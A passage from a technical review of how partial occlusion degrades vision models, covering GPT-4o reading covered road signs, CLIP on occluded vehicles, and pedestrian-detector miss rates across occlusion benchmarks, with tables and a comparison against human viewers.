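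Four systems each answered three times per image, giving 4,680 answers. All four used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One gave a plain description, two followed prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one passed the task through three specialised agents. GPT-4o also marked the answers, both as a lenient judge that scored quality from 0 to 10 and as a strict judge that decided whether each answer meant the same as a reference description.

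The paper shows the average quality scores only in a plot, but its counts of high-scoring answers give two measures of accuracy at each level of coverage. Both measures combine results from the four systems and the two kinds of cover.

| Share of the sign image covered | Answers scoring above 7 out of 10 | Answers scoring above 7 that the strict judge also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3% | 47.2% |
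| 20% | 44.3% | 30.1% |
| 30% | 39.3% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 28.5% | 20.7% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

These curves fall from the start. By either measure, accuracy fell by about 8 points for every 10 points of cover over the first 20%. It fell fastest between 50% and 70% cover, after which it had almost no further to fall. Signs may be less redundant than cars or chairs, because their meaning can depend on one small detail. For example, one of the test signs forbids stopping between certain hours, and hiding a digit changes the rule even if the rest of the sign is clear.

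Both measures fell steeply, but by different amounts. At 70% cover, the share of answers scoring above 7 was an eighth of its value at full visibility, while the share that also satisfied the strict judge was a seventeenth. The strict judge rejected 22% of high-scoring answers at full visibility and 63% at 70% cover, so a high quality score was less reliable on heavily covered signs. The top-ranked system also depended on the judge. One step-by-step prompt had the best average quality, and the other had the most answers accepted as equivalent. The multi-agent system came last on both.

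The strict judge may have been too strict. When one of the researchers marked 49 answers by hand, the judge rejected 17 that the researcher accepted and accepted none that the researcher rejected. The researcher's marks had a correlation of 0.81 with the quality scores. GPT-4o both wrote and marked the answers, so shared blind spots could affect both columns. Newer models would probably score higher, and their curves might have a different shape.

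### Where the cover falls

Noe and colleagues found that quality fell more gradually when the cover rose from the bottom of the sign. They attribute this to the text and symbols in the upper part of many signs, which stay visible until most of the sign is covered. A random block caused a steeper drop between 0% and 50% coverage.

Geometry probably contributes to that difference. A randomly placed block that must stay inside the image covers the middle more often than the edges. A block with the same proportions as the image hides the centre point about 65% of the time when it covers 20% of the image, and always when it covers half. Cover that rises from the bottom does not reach the centre until it hides half the image. Random placement therefore tends to hide the middle of an object, which often contains the most useful detail.

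To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to move an occluder of fixed size across the target and report accuracy at each place. Some experiments vary the occluder's size but place it at random. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026), for example, black rectangles at random positions covered about 8%, 15% or 25% of whole street scenes. Because a rectangle over a quarter of a scene might hide every pedestrian or none, the results do not separate the effect of size from that of position.

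An occluder can also affect detection by covering the target's surroundings. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* varied separately how much of the vehicles and how much of their surroundings was covered. It tested Faster R-CNN, trained on unoccluded vehicles and scored at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Vehicle hidden | Correct with 0–20% of the surroundings covered | Correct with 40–60% of the surroundings covered |
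|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 88.8% | 83.6% |
| 40–60% | 72.9% | 60.7% |
| 60–80% | 46.3% | 27.0% |

In both columns, errors grow faster as more of the vehicle is hidden. In the first, accuracy started at 98.0% with nothing covered and fell by about 3, then 8, then 13 points for each additional ten percentage points of the vehicle hidden. Covering more of the surroundings lowered accuracy by 5 points when the vehicle was mostly visible and by 19 points when it was mostly hidden. The detector seems to rely more on the background when less of the vehicle is visible. Occluders around the vehicle also caused errors in the stage that proposes candidate boxes.

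### Texture and the size of the pieces

If the mixed-features explanation is right, errors should change with an occluder's texture even when its outline stays the same. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) tested this on photographs of 196 categories of car. They made irregular masks from computer-generated noise and filled them with either plain grey or textures cut from photographs of vegetation, smoke and rubble. The classifier was trained on unoccluded cars.

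Textured occluders reduced accuracy more than grey ones, and vegetation and rubble reduced it more than smoke, which has fewer sharp details. Gijzen and colleagues also mapped the image regions that most influenced the network. With grey masks, these regions were mainly on the visible parts of the car. With vegetation or rubble in the same place, they were often on the occluder. Grey and textured masks hide the same pixels, so lost information cannot explain this difference. It is good evidence that occluders add misleading features, at least in a task as fine as telling types of car apart.

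How an occluder is divided up can matter even more than its texture. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle in steps of 5%. They tested versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Some occluders were large connected shapes, such as six vertical bars or a blank area sliding in from the left. Others were thin streaks imitating rain, or dots one to three pixels wide imitating snow. All the occluders were the same plain grey and covered the same share of the image at each step.

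One of the stronger versions identified 81.0% of the uncovered vehicles. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 points, to 59%, when bars covered about 80% of the image, and by 60.2 points, to 21%, when rain covered the same area. These results are nearly 39 points apart, so a single curve of accuracy against covered area would be off by 19 points or more for at least one of these occluders.

Bars leave clean strips across the whole vehicle, so pieces of the hull, turret and wheels stay visible. Rain and snow break up every part at once. Even at 20% cover, streaks began to shift the model's attention from the vehicle towards the background, whereas when the sliding blank area covered part of the vehicle, its attention stayed on the visible parts.

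A network's design matters mainly when the cover is scattered. A convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP both classified 34.8% of the uncovered images correctly. Averaged across all levels of snow, the transformer kept 60.0% of that accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38.2%. With the sliding blank area, the figures were 74.8% and 72.2%. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that a transformer can compare distant parts of the image from its first layers, while a convolutional network first combines neighbouring pixels and so mixes the occluder into many of its features.

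Foliage lies somewhere between a solid panel and snow. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers, 2026) imitated it with randomly placed triangles in front of a cartoon ape. CLIP had to choose among 24 labels and failed once the triangles covered more than about 30% of the image. At 90%, it was right 2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The triangles were the same plain grey as the background, so fragmentation can make a classifier fail without any distracting texture. The test used a single drawing, so the 30% threshold may not hold for other objects.

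### Training on occluded images

If errors rise with occlusion partly because detectors have seen few occluded objects, training on such objects should make errors rise more slowly. King and colleagues tested a YOLO detector on groceries in cupboards, on counters and in refrigerators, often behind other items. It scored 51.1% after training on unoccluded images, 70.3% after training on occluded ones and 79.2% after training on both. Part of the gain from combining the two sets may come from having more images. The study did not grade the test images by occlusion, so it does not show at which levels of occlusion the detector improved.

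*Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* gives results for five grades of natural occlusion in photographs that the researchers sorted by hand. Training Faster R-CNN on vehicles behind pasted cut-outs raised its average precision from 81.7% to 85.1% in the lightest grade and from 24.6% to 45.6% in the heaviest. The missing-examples explanation predicts this much larger gain under heavy occlusion. CutOut, a simpler method that blanks out random squares during training, raised the heaviest grade only to 33.3%. Even with the better training, average precision in the heaviest grade was only slightly more than half that in the lightest, so missing examples are at most part of the cause.

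Training only on clear images can make accuracy fall faster as occlusion increases. van Woerden and colleagues kept one version of CLIP fixed and trained a new final layer on unoccluded military vehicles. Accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 84.0%. But with 30% of the image behind snow, the retrained model scored 43.1%, below the original's 49.1%. The retrained model had lost nearly half its accuracy, and the original about an eighth. The new layer had probably learned to depend on details that are lost early as snow cover increases.

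Retraining the whole network gave a better result, with 93.3% accuracy on clear images and accuracy about as high as the original's or better at every level of snow. Yet the retrained network got a lower robustness score than the original on the researchers' main measure, 44.5% against 54.0%. That measure divides the average accuracy over all levels by the accuracy on clear images, so improving on clear images can lower the score. Multiplying each score by the network's clear-image accuracy gives average accuracies of about 42% for the retrained network and 30% for the original. The retrained network is therefore the better choice for a system that has to recognise as many vehicles as possible.

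### Masking the occluder or recovering what it hides

Gijzen and colleagues tried to remove the misleading features directly. Their method, OASIC, has three steps.

1. A separate program compares each part of the picture with reference images of unoccluded cars. It marks areas that look unlike any part of a car as probably hidden.
2. The method paints those areas plain grey. No hidden part of the car comes back, but the occluder's texture disappears.
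3. It estimates how much of the image is hidden and picks a classifier to match. The researchers had trained a set of classifiers on grey-masked cars, with the maximum cover ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

The area under each accuracy curve is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion. OASIC scored 23.7 points higher on this measure than a classifier trained on unoccluded cars, and 18.5 points higher than one trained on cars behind vegetation. Ordinary training on vegetation therefore added only about 5 points, and masking combined with choosing a classifier added the rest. The improvements were largest under severe occlusion.

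The gain supports two of the proposed mechanisms. Painting over an occluder adds no information about the car, so any benefit from that step suggests that the occluder's texture had been causing errors. No single classifier was best at every level, and each did best near the upper end of its own training range, which fits the idea that models lack suitable training examples. The two effects are hard to separate because the classifiers had trained on grey masks, so painting the test images grey also made them more like the training images. The published totals do not show how much of the 18.5-point gain came from each step.

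OASIC's first step, which looks for hidden pixels, becomes less accurate as more of the image is hidden. Its accuracy is measured as the chance that the program ranks a hidden pixel as more suspicious than a visible one, where 50% is guessing. For rubble, this fell from 94% when a fifth of the image was hidden to 58% when four-fifths were. For vegetation, it fell from 96% to 67%. With so little of the car visible, the program is less able to identify which part of the image is the car.

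Pflugfelder and colleagues instead recovered the missing information from video. As the cartoon ape moved behind the triangles, each frame exposed different fragments. Their program estimated the movement, shifted the frames to line up the ape, and averaged them, which sharpened the ape and blurred the cover. At around 90% cover, about 84% of the ape was visible in at least one frame. CLIP's accuracy was 70% on the combined image, compared with 2% on a single frame, so combining frames reversed most of the failure. But averaging also blurred the triangles' edges, so part of the gain could come from less interference by those edges.

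The same method did not always work on real footage. It recovered a person walking behind leaves in a park, and CLIP then labelled the person correctly. With a car behind a garden fence, the repeating slats led the program to choose a movement that gave a worse picture than another candidate did. A parked car poses a further difficulty if it hides a pedestrian's legs for the whole approach, because no frame shows them.

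### Limits of pasted rectangles

Drawing a rectangle on a photograph gives researchers exact control over the covered area, but it can understate or overstate the errors that a real occluder would cause. Black or grey rectangles have no texture, and the comparison in *OASIC* suggests that bushes covering the same area would cause more errors. But a large rectangle near the middle of an object may hide more useful detail than a car bonnet that covers the object from the ground up. Real occluders also cast shadows and blend with the scene at their edges. A model trained on pasted patches may learn to recognise the patches themselves.

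Most of the tests also skip the step of finding the object. The orientation model received a crop around each target, and the sign readers received images of individual signs. A driving system must first locate a partly hidden pedestrian in a full street scene, and occlusion can make it fail before classification begins.

A detector that beats ordinary ones on pasted occluders can do worse than them in natural clutter. King and colleagues tested the detector from *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* on their groceries. Its best versions had averaged 81% on vehicles behind pasted cut-outs, compared with 67% for Faster R-CNN. On the groceries, its precision was about 10%, while an ordinary YOLO detector, also trained only on unoccluded images, reached 51%. King and colleagues attribute the poor result to the crowded scenes, because the earlier tests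 mostly showed one object at a time. The objects and training images changed along with the occluders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pasting.

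## Pedestrian detection at different levels of occlusion

Dataset builders label how much of each pedestrian is hidden, sort the pedestrians into a few levels by the share hidden, and score detectors on each level separately. They rely on labels because researchers cannot control how much of a pedestrian the parked cars, hedges and crowds hide in street photographs. The levels do not measure the physical size of the occluder.

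### How four datasets define their levels

Four widely used sets of street images are Caltech (the Los Angeles video of Dollár and colleagues), CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and KITTI. Their occlusion levels have similar names but different boundaries.

| Dataset | Lightest level | Middle level | Heaviest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | partial: 1–35% hidden | heavy: 35–80% | full: over 80% |
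| CityPersons | bare: up to 10% | partial: 10–35% | heavy: over 35% |
| EuroCity Persons | low: 10–40% | moderate: 40–80% | strong: over 80% |
| KITTI | fully visible | partly occluded | largely occluded |

A pedestrian with 38% of the body hidden is classed as "heavy" occlusion in Caltech and CityPersons but "low" in EuroCity Persons. The same pedestrian would be "partial" in two other datasets that Gilroy and colleagues list, one of cyclists and one that adds infrared images. KITTI gives no percentages for its occlusion levels, so 38% can't be matched to any of them.

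Researchers define occlusion levels differently even within CityPersons. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, set an occlusion limit only for their main test, "reasonable", which covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and up to 35% hidden. Feifel and colleagues count everyone above 35% as heavily occluded, as the table does, whereas Gilroy and colleagues list heavy occlusion as 35% to 75%. A person with only their head showing over a wall might therefore count in one "heavy" score and not in another.

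Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019) also call the main test in *EuroCity Persons* "reasonable", but it includes pedestrians who are at least 40 pixels tall and up to 40% hidden. A tall enough pedestrian who is 38% hidden therefore counts towards the main score in EuroCity Persons but not in CityPersons.

Datasets also differ in how they draw bounding boxes. CityPersons gives every full-extent box the same proportions, so a slim, fully visible person can be measured as 30% occluded and classed as "partial". Braun and colleagues instead drew boxes around the outermost parts of the body, because pedestrians vary so much in shape. Feifel and colleagues show a CityPersons image in which the "reasonable" test leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle. They attribute this to the test's reliance on box visibility and height.

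### Why two or three levels cannot locate a bend

Broad occlusion levels also hide how the miss rate changes within each level. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians who are less than 35% hidden. Beyond that point, detector A misses 50%, however much more is hidden. Detector B still misses 10% until 60% of the pedestrian is hidden, then misses everyone. Detector C's miss rate rises in a straight line from 10% to 90%.

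| Share hidden | Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Detector C misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 37% |
| 70% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Average from 35% to 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If pedestrians are spread evenly within the level, a benchmark with Caltech's boundaries gives all three detectors the same two scores, 10% and 50%, even though detector B is by far the best at detecting people who are half hidden and useless for people who are 70% hidden.

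The score also depends on how hidden the pedestrians within a level are. Detector C would score 19% if everyone in the heavy level were 40% hidden and 81% if everyone were 75% hidden. The same detector can therefore get very different "heavy" scores on two datasets with identical level boundaries.

Benchmark results often leave out the highest levels of occlusion. In Caltech, Dollár and colleagues found that 44% of the occluded boxes were more than 80% hidden, 35% were in the heavy level and 10% were in the partial level. The remaining 11% had occluders that the boxes could not represent. The researchers treated people who were more than 80% hidden as fully occluded, so Caltech's partial and heavy scores do not show how well detectors perform when less than 20% of a person is visible.

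### Scores at light and heavy occlusion

Most of the scores below are log-average miss rates, so a score of 50% does not mean that a vehicle with one fixed confidence threshold would miss half the pedestrians.

Dollár and colleagues tested 16 detectors built between 2004 and 2010. The detector that did best on clearly visible pedestrians had a log-average miss rate of 48% on them and 73% on partly occluded ones. For another detector, which modelled body parts separately, the rate rose from 61% to 81%. Occlusion hurt detectors with part models about as much as those without, although part models should help if visible parts can stand in for hidden ones. These systems predate modern neural networks, so their scores are only of historical interest.

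By 2017, Zhang and colleagues had reduced the miss rate on Caltech's "reasonable" subset to 10.3% with an adapted Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector described earlier. Its miss rate on heavily occluded pedestrians was still 68.3%. Extra training on CityPersons, which has far more occluded people, lowered the miss rate by about 1 percentage point on the reasonable subset and by roughly 10 points on heavily occluded pedestrians.

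EuroCity Persons better isolates the effect of the training examples. Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN once on pedestrians up to 40% hidden and once on pedestrians up to 80% hidden, all at least 40 pixels tall.

| Pedestrians used for training | Score on those under 40% hidden | Score on those 40–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% hidden | 7.4% | 50.8% |
| Up to 80% hidden | 7.9% | 34.2% |

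With the same detector design and test images, adding the more heavily hidden pedestrians to the training set shrank the difference between the two levels from 43 points to 26 and raised the error on the easier level by half a point. About 40% of the original difference therefore came from the choice of training examples, but the detector still did far worse on heavily hidden people. YOLOv3, trained on people up to 80% hidden, showed a similar difference, with errors of 8.5% on the easier level and 37.0% on the harder one.

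Adding artificial occlusion during training did not reliably have the same effect. Onyenweaku and colleagues raised average precision on hard KITTI cases by 4.1 points by blanking out parts of pedestrians, but a related method lowered it by 0.4 points on hard CityPersons cases. They blanked out parts only when more than half of the pedestrian remained visible, so the detectors may still have been trained on few heavily occluded pedestrians.

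CityPersons is the usual place to compare specialised pedestrian detectors. Feifel and colleagues collected these published scores:

| Detector | Up to 10% hidden | 10–35% hidden | Over 35% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| Beta R-CNN (2020) | 6.4% | 10.3% | 47.1% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |

The best score for heavy occlusion in their collection was 32.6%, from F2DNet in 2022, which scored 8.7% on the two lighter levels combined. Newer scores are not clearly better. On Wizwand's *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons highly occluded (HO)*, a leaderboard of scores from papers, the best score for heavy occlusion is 36.9%, from the detector PedesFormer in an entry dated January 2026. The leaderboard omits F2DNet, so it may also omit stronger recent detectors. It has no scores for lightly occluded pedestrians,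 so readers cannot tell from it whether the difference between the levels has changed.

The scores suggest that errors grow faster at higher occlusion. If the average pedestrian in each of the two lighter levels is in the middle of the range, at 5% and 22.5% hidden, CSP's score rises between those levels by 1.8 points for each additional 10% of the body hidden. Between the partial and heavy levels, it rises by 39 points in total. That would be about 10 points for each additional 10% if pedestrians in the heavy level were 60% hidden on average, and 5 points even if they were all almost completely hidden.

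Comparing the occlusion levels does not show where errors begin to rise. It also does not show how much of the rise the hidden area causes, because the levels contain different people. Heavily occluded pedestrians are often in crowds, where some misses may occur because the detector deletes overlapping boxes. In the CityPersons validation images, Feifel and colleagues counted 438 pedestrians occluded by other people, 364 by objects, and 130 by both.

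Researchers also train and select detectors in ways that favour lightly occluded pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues trained their CityPersons baselines only on the "reasonable" group, and Feifel and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on that group. The EuroCity results suggest that such training choices can add many points to the error rate for heavily occluded pedestrians.

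### A benchmark with ten levels

To measure detection at finer steps of occlusion, Gilroy and colleagues (2022) built a test set of 820 pedestrians in 724 images. They divided the pedestrians into ten levels, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, with at least 55 in each. Some images had natural occluders, and in others the researchers had pasted occluders over fully visible people. Many of the images came from a collection made for recognising the same person in different photographs. The team measured occlusion with its body-surface-area method and checked complicated cases at very high occlusion by hand. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues published a revised account of the benchmark in *Replacing the human driver* (2023).

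The seven detectors tested were all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, not specifically on street scenes. Two-stage detectors first pick out promising regions and then classify them, while one-stage detectors directly classify a dense grid of candidate boxes. CenterNet predicts each object's centre and works out the box size from there. Overall average precision, in its stricter form, was as follows:

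| Detector | Type | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | centre point | 53.3% |
| SSDlite | one-stage | 46.4% |
| SSD | one-stage | 41.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | 41.1% |
| R-FCN | two-stage | 41.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 39.8% |
| RetinaNet | one-stage | 36.1% |

For most models, the share of pedestrians detected began to fall markedly once more than 50% of the body was hidden. RetinaNet's detection rate began to fall markedly at 30% occlusion, and above that level it missed more pedestrians than any other model. SSD and SSDlite still detected a very high share at 60% occlusion. CenterNet had the highest average precision up to 80% occlusion, and Mask R-CNN had the highest above that.

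The curves bend at different levels of occlusion for different detectors, which a test with only a partial and a heavy level could not have shown. The exact positions of the bends are less certain. With 55 pedestrians in a level and a true miss rate of 50%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 13 points either way. Different people also appear at each level, and the surface-area measure changes in jumps when a joint disappears. A bend reported at 50% occlusion could plausibly be at 40% or 60%.

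The detectors are several generations old, so the benchmark is now most useful as a method. Its curves should not be treated as those of a current driving system.

### Why SSD found so many hidden pedestrians

SSD and SSDlite detected more of the heavily occluded pedestrians than the other models did, but produced about 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, and about 16 times as many as Mask R-CNN. In the image described earlier, SSD returned 84 boxes and Faster R-CNN returned four.

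A pedestrian counts as found if any box matches, so a detector that returns dozens of uncertain boxes has many chances to find each one. SSD also lacks the filtering stage of the two-stage detectors, so its output keeps weakly supported boxes on half-hidden people, along with many boxes on lamp posts and shadows. Raising the confidence threshold would remove most of these false positives, but it would also remove correct boxes with low scores, like the one that scored 0.22 in that image.

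The one-stage design may not be the whole explanation, since RetinaNet also classifies a dense grid of candidates but found the fewest heavily hidden pedestrians. Gilroy and colleagues took SSD and SSDlite from the Torchvision software library and the other five models from Voxel51. Libraries can differ in the default score below which they drop boxes, and the researchers do not report the thresholds they used. Part of the hundredfold difference could therefore come from different thresholds.

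These extra boxes barely affect average precision. The metric is calculated by ranking a detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest, so false positives that score below the correct detections lower it by almost nothing. This is how SSD could tie with Mask R-CNN on average precision despite its many more false positives. A fairer comparison of two detectors' misses would set each one's threshold to give the same number of false positives per image.

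Mask R-CNN shows a milder version of the same trade-off. At occlusion levels above 40%, it detected more pedestrians than Faster R-CNN but produced about four times as many false positives. For all the models, the number of false positives hardly changed with occlusion, because most of them were unrelated to the pedestrian in the image.

### Hidden legs and hidden heads

Two people who are both 40% hidden may have different parts of their bodies hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* examined this in 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall from EuroCity Persons images. Each pedestrian had labels showing whether each of 17 points on the body was visible. For every point, the researchers subtracted the miss rate of people with that point visible from the miss rate of people with it hidden.

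Averaged over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher for pedestrians with hidden ankles, knees and hips, 12.2 points higher for those with hidden wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points higher for those with hidden eyes, ears and nose.

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Rise with left ankle hidden | Rise with nose hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
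| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 points | 2.5 points |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 points | 4.2 points |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 32.9 points | 5.6 points |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 32.7 points | 5.6 points |
| YOLOv12-S, retrained on CityPersons | 22.9% | 20.9 points | 3.7 points |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 points | 2.8 points |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 points | 4.4 points |
| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 points | 4.7 points |

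The pattern holds for all eight detectors, but its size varies widely. YOLOv12-X missed fewer people overall than CSP, but its miss rate rose twice as much when an ankle was hidden. An overall score would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between them for a street lined with parked cars. These miss rates also come without matching false-positive rates, so a low miss rate may partly reflect a detector's tendency to return more boxes.

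Detectors may miss people with hidden legs more often because more of their bodies are covered, rather than because detectors rely on legs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector misses 5% of lightly hidden people and 40% of heavily hidden ones, whichever parts are hidden. If 60% of people with a hidden ankle are heavily hidden, but only 10% of those with a visible ankle are, the miss rates are 26% and 8.5%. The 17.5-point gap comes entirely from how much of the body is hidden, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the detector relies on the ankle.

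For facial features, by contrast, 4.7 points probably understates the effect of an object covering the head. Nearly half of the pedestrians had hidden eyes, often presumably because they were facing away from the camera. The detectors missed people seen from behind less often than people facing the camera, so including those seen from behind lowers the miss rate for "hidden eyes".

Gilroy and colleagues split their test set into 568 pedestrians whose heads were visible and 252 whose heads were hidden, and ran Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet on each group. In both groups, detection declined as more of the body was hidden. They concluded that these detectors did not particularly depend on seeing a head.

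The two findings are compatible. Gilroy and colleagues kept the head's visibility fixed and varied how much of the pedestrian was hidden, while *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared one body part at a time without holding that amount constant. Together they suggest that the amount hidden matters whether or not the head is visible, and that the lower body may matter more than the face. They leave open whether hiding a person's legs harms detection more than hiding the same area of the head and shoulders.

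A hidden head may be harder for a detector to handle than hidden legs. Among the errors of their best detector, Braun and colleagues found misses in which the head was hidden, and they considered these cases particularly difficult because training images contain few of them. Hidden legs may still account for most misses, because parked cars hide legs far more often than anything hides heads. To find out which is harder to handle, researchers would have to cover equal areas of the same people from below, from above and from the side.

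### Results for recent detectors

Few recent papers report enough data to plot error against level of occlusion. In *Occlusion-Aware Image and Video Perception for Vulnerable Road User Detection*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies published between 2009 and 2025. They found many claims that systems were ready for real use hard to assess, partly because the papers did not report results for specific levels of occlusion. Evidence was strongest for pedestrians who were still partly visible and much thinner for cyclists and for people who were completely hidden.

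In *DensePed-Lite*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) tested their own small detector, designed for occluded crowds, against a range of others on CityPersons. It found 52.9% of the pedestrians, compared with 51.3% for YOLOv11n, the model they had modified, and 49.6% for the newer YOLO26n. Precision also rose, from 76.0% to 79.7%, so the gain did not come from simply accepting more uncertain boxes.

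Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better handling of occlusion, but they report only overall scores, so the extra 1.6 points could just as well come from detecting more small pedestrians in plain view. They also shrank the images to 640 by 640 pixels, about a third of their original width, which makes distant people very hard to find. Nearly half the pedestrians went undetected, and it is impossible to tell from these scores how many of them were occluded. Most of the detectors were chosen for speed on modest hardware, so the results are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do.

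*Beyond Overall Accuracy* includes two versions of YOLOv12, a 2025 design, but it reports their misses by body part rather than by how much of the pedestrian is hidden. In November 2026, Onyenweaku and colleagues reported miss rates by occlusion level for YOLOv8x, a 2023 detector that they had trained on KITTI's street scenes.

| KITTI label | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Fully visible | 3% |
| Partly occluded | 10% |
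| Largely occluded | 27% |

The miss rate roughly triples at each step, but KITTI's labels only rank occlusion levels, so this doesn't show whether misses rise faster as more of the pedestrian is hidden. If "partly" meant 20% hidden and "largely" meant 70%, the miss rate would rise by 3.5 points per ten points of occlusion up to "partly" and by 3.4 points from there to "largely", which is nearly a straight line. If they meant 30% and 60%, the corresponding rises would be 2.3 and 5.7 points.

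The figures are also specific to this detector and these streets. The study does not report the confidence threshold used, and a different threshold would change all three figures. When the researchers tested KITTI-trained detectors on 350 images from Lagos, average precision fell from 88% to 45%. Detectors trained on CityPersons reached 74% on the same images. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so the researchers could not determine whether heavily occluded people accounted for more of the loss.

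### Distance as another explanation

Occluded pedestrians in the KITTI test were farther away on average than visible ones (16.9 m versus 13.2 m). More distant people cover fewer pixels and are harder to detect even in plain view, so some of the 27% may be due to distance.

Detectors can miss many pedestrians who appear small in the image. In tests by Dollár and colleagues, the detector that did best on visible pedestrians had a miss rate of 22% for those at least 80 pixels tall and 80% for those between 30 and 80 pixels. Partial occlusion raised its miss rate by only 25 points. Modern detectors do much better, but small size still increases their errors. Feifel and colleagues trained four types of network and compared their results on clearly visible people within about 22 m of the vehicle and those farther away. Miss rates were between 3.8% and 5.2% for the nearer group and between 9.0%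 and 12.4% for the farther group.

Onyenweaku and colleagues report how many detections, but not how many misses, fell into each distance band. They trained three copies of the detector, so each pedestrian could produce up to three detections. The detection counts allow a rough upper estimate if we assume the case most favourable to the distance explanation, in which every missed pedestrian, visible or occluded, stood more than 20 m away.

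1. The detectors made 1,237 detections of visible pedestrians, 318 of them beyond 20 m. A miss rate of 3% adds about 38 misses. Beyond 20 m, they would then have missed 38 out of 356, or 11%.
2. They made 269 detections of largely occluded pedestrians, 100 of them beyond 20 m. A miss rate of 27% adds about 100 misses. Some 200 out of 369, or 54%, would then have been beyond 20 m.
3. If occlusion made no difference, the detectors would have missed 11% of that 54%, which is about 6% of all largely occluded pedestrians.

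The actual figure was 27%, so the difference in distance between the groups probably explains only a small part of the rise. But "beyond 20 m" has no upper limit, and if the missed pedestrians were mostly at 50 m and the visible ones at 25 m, distance could explain more.

Researchers could test whether distance causes the extra misses among occluded pedestrians by matching people at similar distances. They would sort pedestrians into narrow bands of distance or size, compare the miss rates of visible and occluded people within each band, and average the differences using the same weights for both groups. If the difference disappeared, distance would explain the extra misses, but if it stayed at about 24 points, distance could not be the main cause.

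Pedestrians can be matched by image height or by distance, and the two differ because a child 1.10 m tall at 10 m looks about as tall in the image as a 1.75 m adult at 16 m. Matching by image height keeps the number of pixels per person similar, which isolates the effect of occlusion on recognition. Matching by distance keeps the size difference between adults and children and shows how misses vary among people a vehicle would reach at the same time. The height should be that of the full-extent box, because the visible part of an occluded person is shorter.

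*Beyond Overall Accuracy* made a coarse check for the effect of pedestrian size by repeating its analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. Hidden lower-body joints were still associated with the largest rise in misses, so small, distant people had not created that pattern. But heights still varied widely among the taller pedestrians, and the check did not address how much of each person was hidden overall.

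Lighting, pose and crowding would still differ after matching by size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors' miss rates were 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. Someone waiting between parked cars may well be standing still, and someone stepping out from between them is usually side-on to traffic.

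Video would provide closer matches. Dollár and colleagues found that 53% of the pedestrians in the Caltech dataset were occluded in some frames and fully visible in others. Researchers could compare a detector's results for the same person just before and just after a parked car hides their legs. Clothing, lighting and distance would hardly change in that fraction of a second, so a miss in only the second frame would be much stronger evidence that the occluder caused it.

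## How people compare with machines

A detector may miss a largely hidden pedestrian because the visible part contains too little information to recognise a person, or because the detector fails to use the information available. Human accuracy on the same image helps to separate these explanations. If most people recognise the target, the visible part held enough information, and a better model could in principle recognise it too. A target that nobody recognises may still be recognisable, because people also overlook useful detail.

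### Photographs with real occluders

Kassaw and colleagues compared 20 people with 14 versions of image classifiers. They cropped images of objects in 23 classes, including parrots, tigers and aeroplanes, from a video collection. Its labels give only three levels of occlusion, whereas *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* uses nine in its sweep. To make occlusion the main difficulty, the researchers removed blurred images and those smaller than 10,000 pixels. They selected eight images per class at each level, 552 in all.

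Each person classified 200 of these images, which took about an hour. They narrowed down the 23 possible names by answering a series of questions, such as whether the image showed an animal, and clicked on the object they meant. About seven people saw each image. The researchers compared each person's accuracy with that of others who had seen the same images, and excluded the two who did worst.

The table gives the best version of each general-purpose model, and two methods designed for occlusion.

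| Viewer or model | Type | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | convolutional | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
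| VGG-16 | convolutional | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
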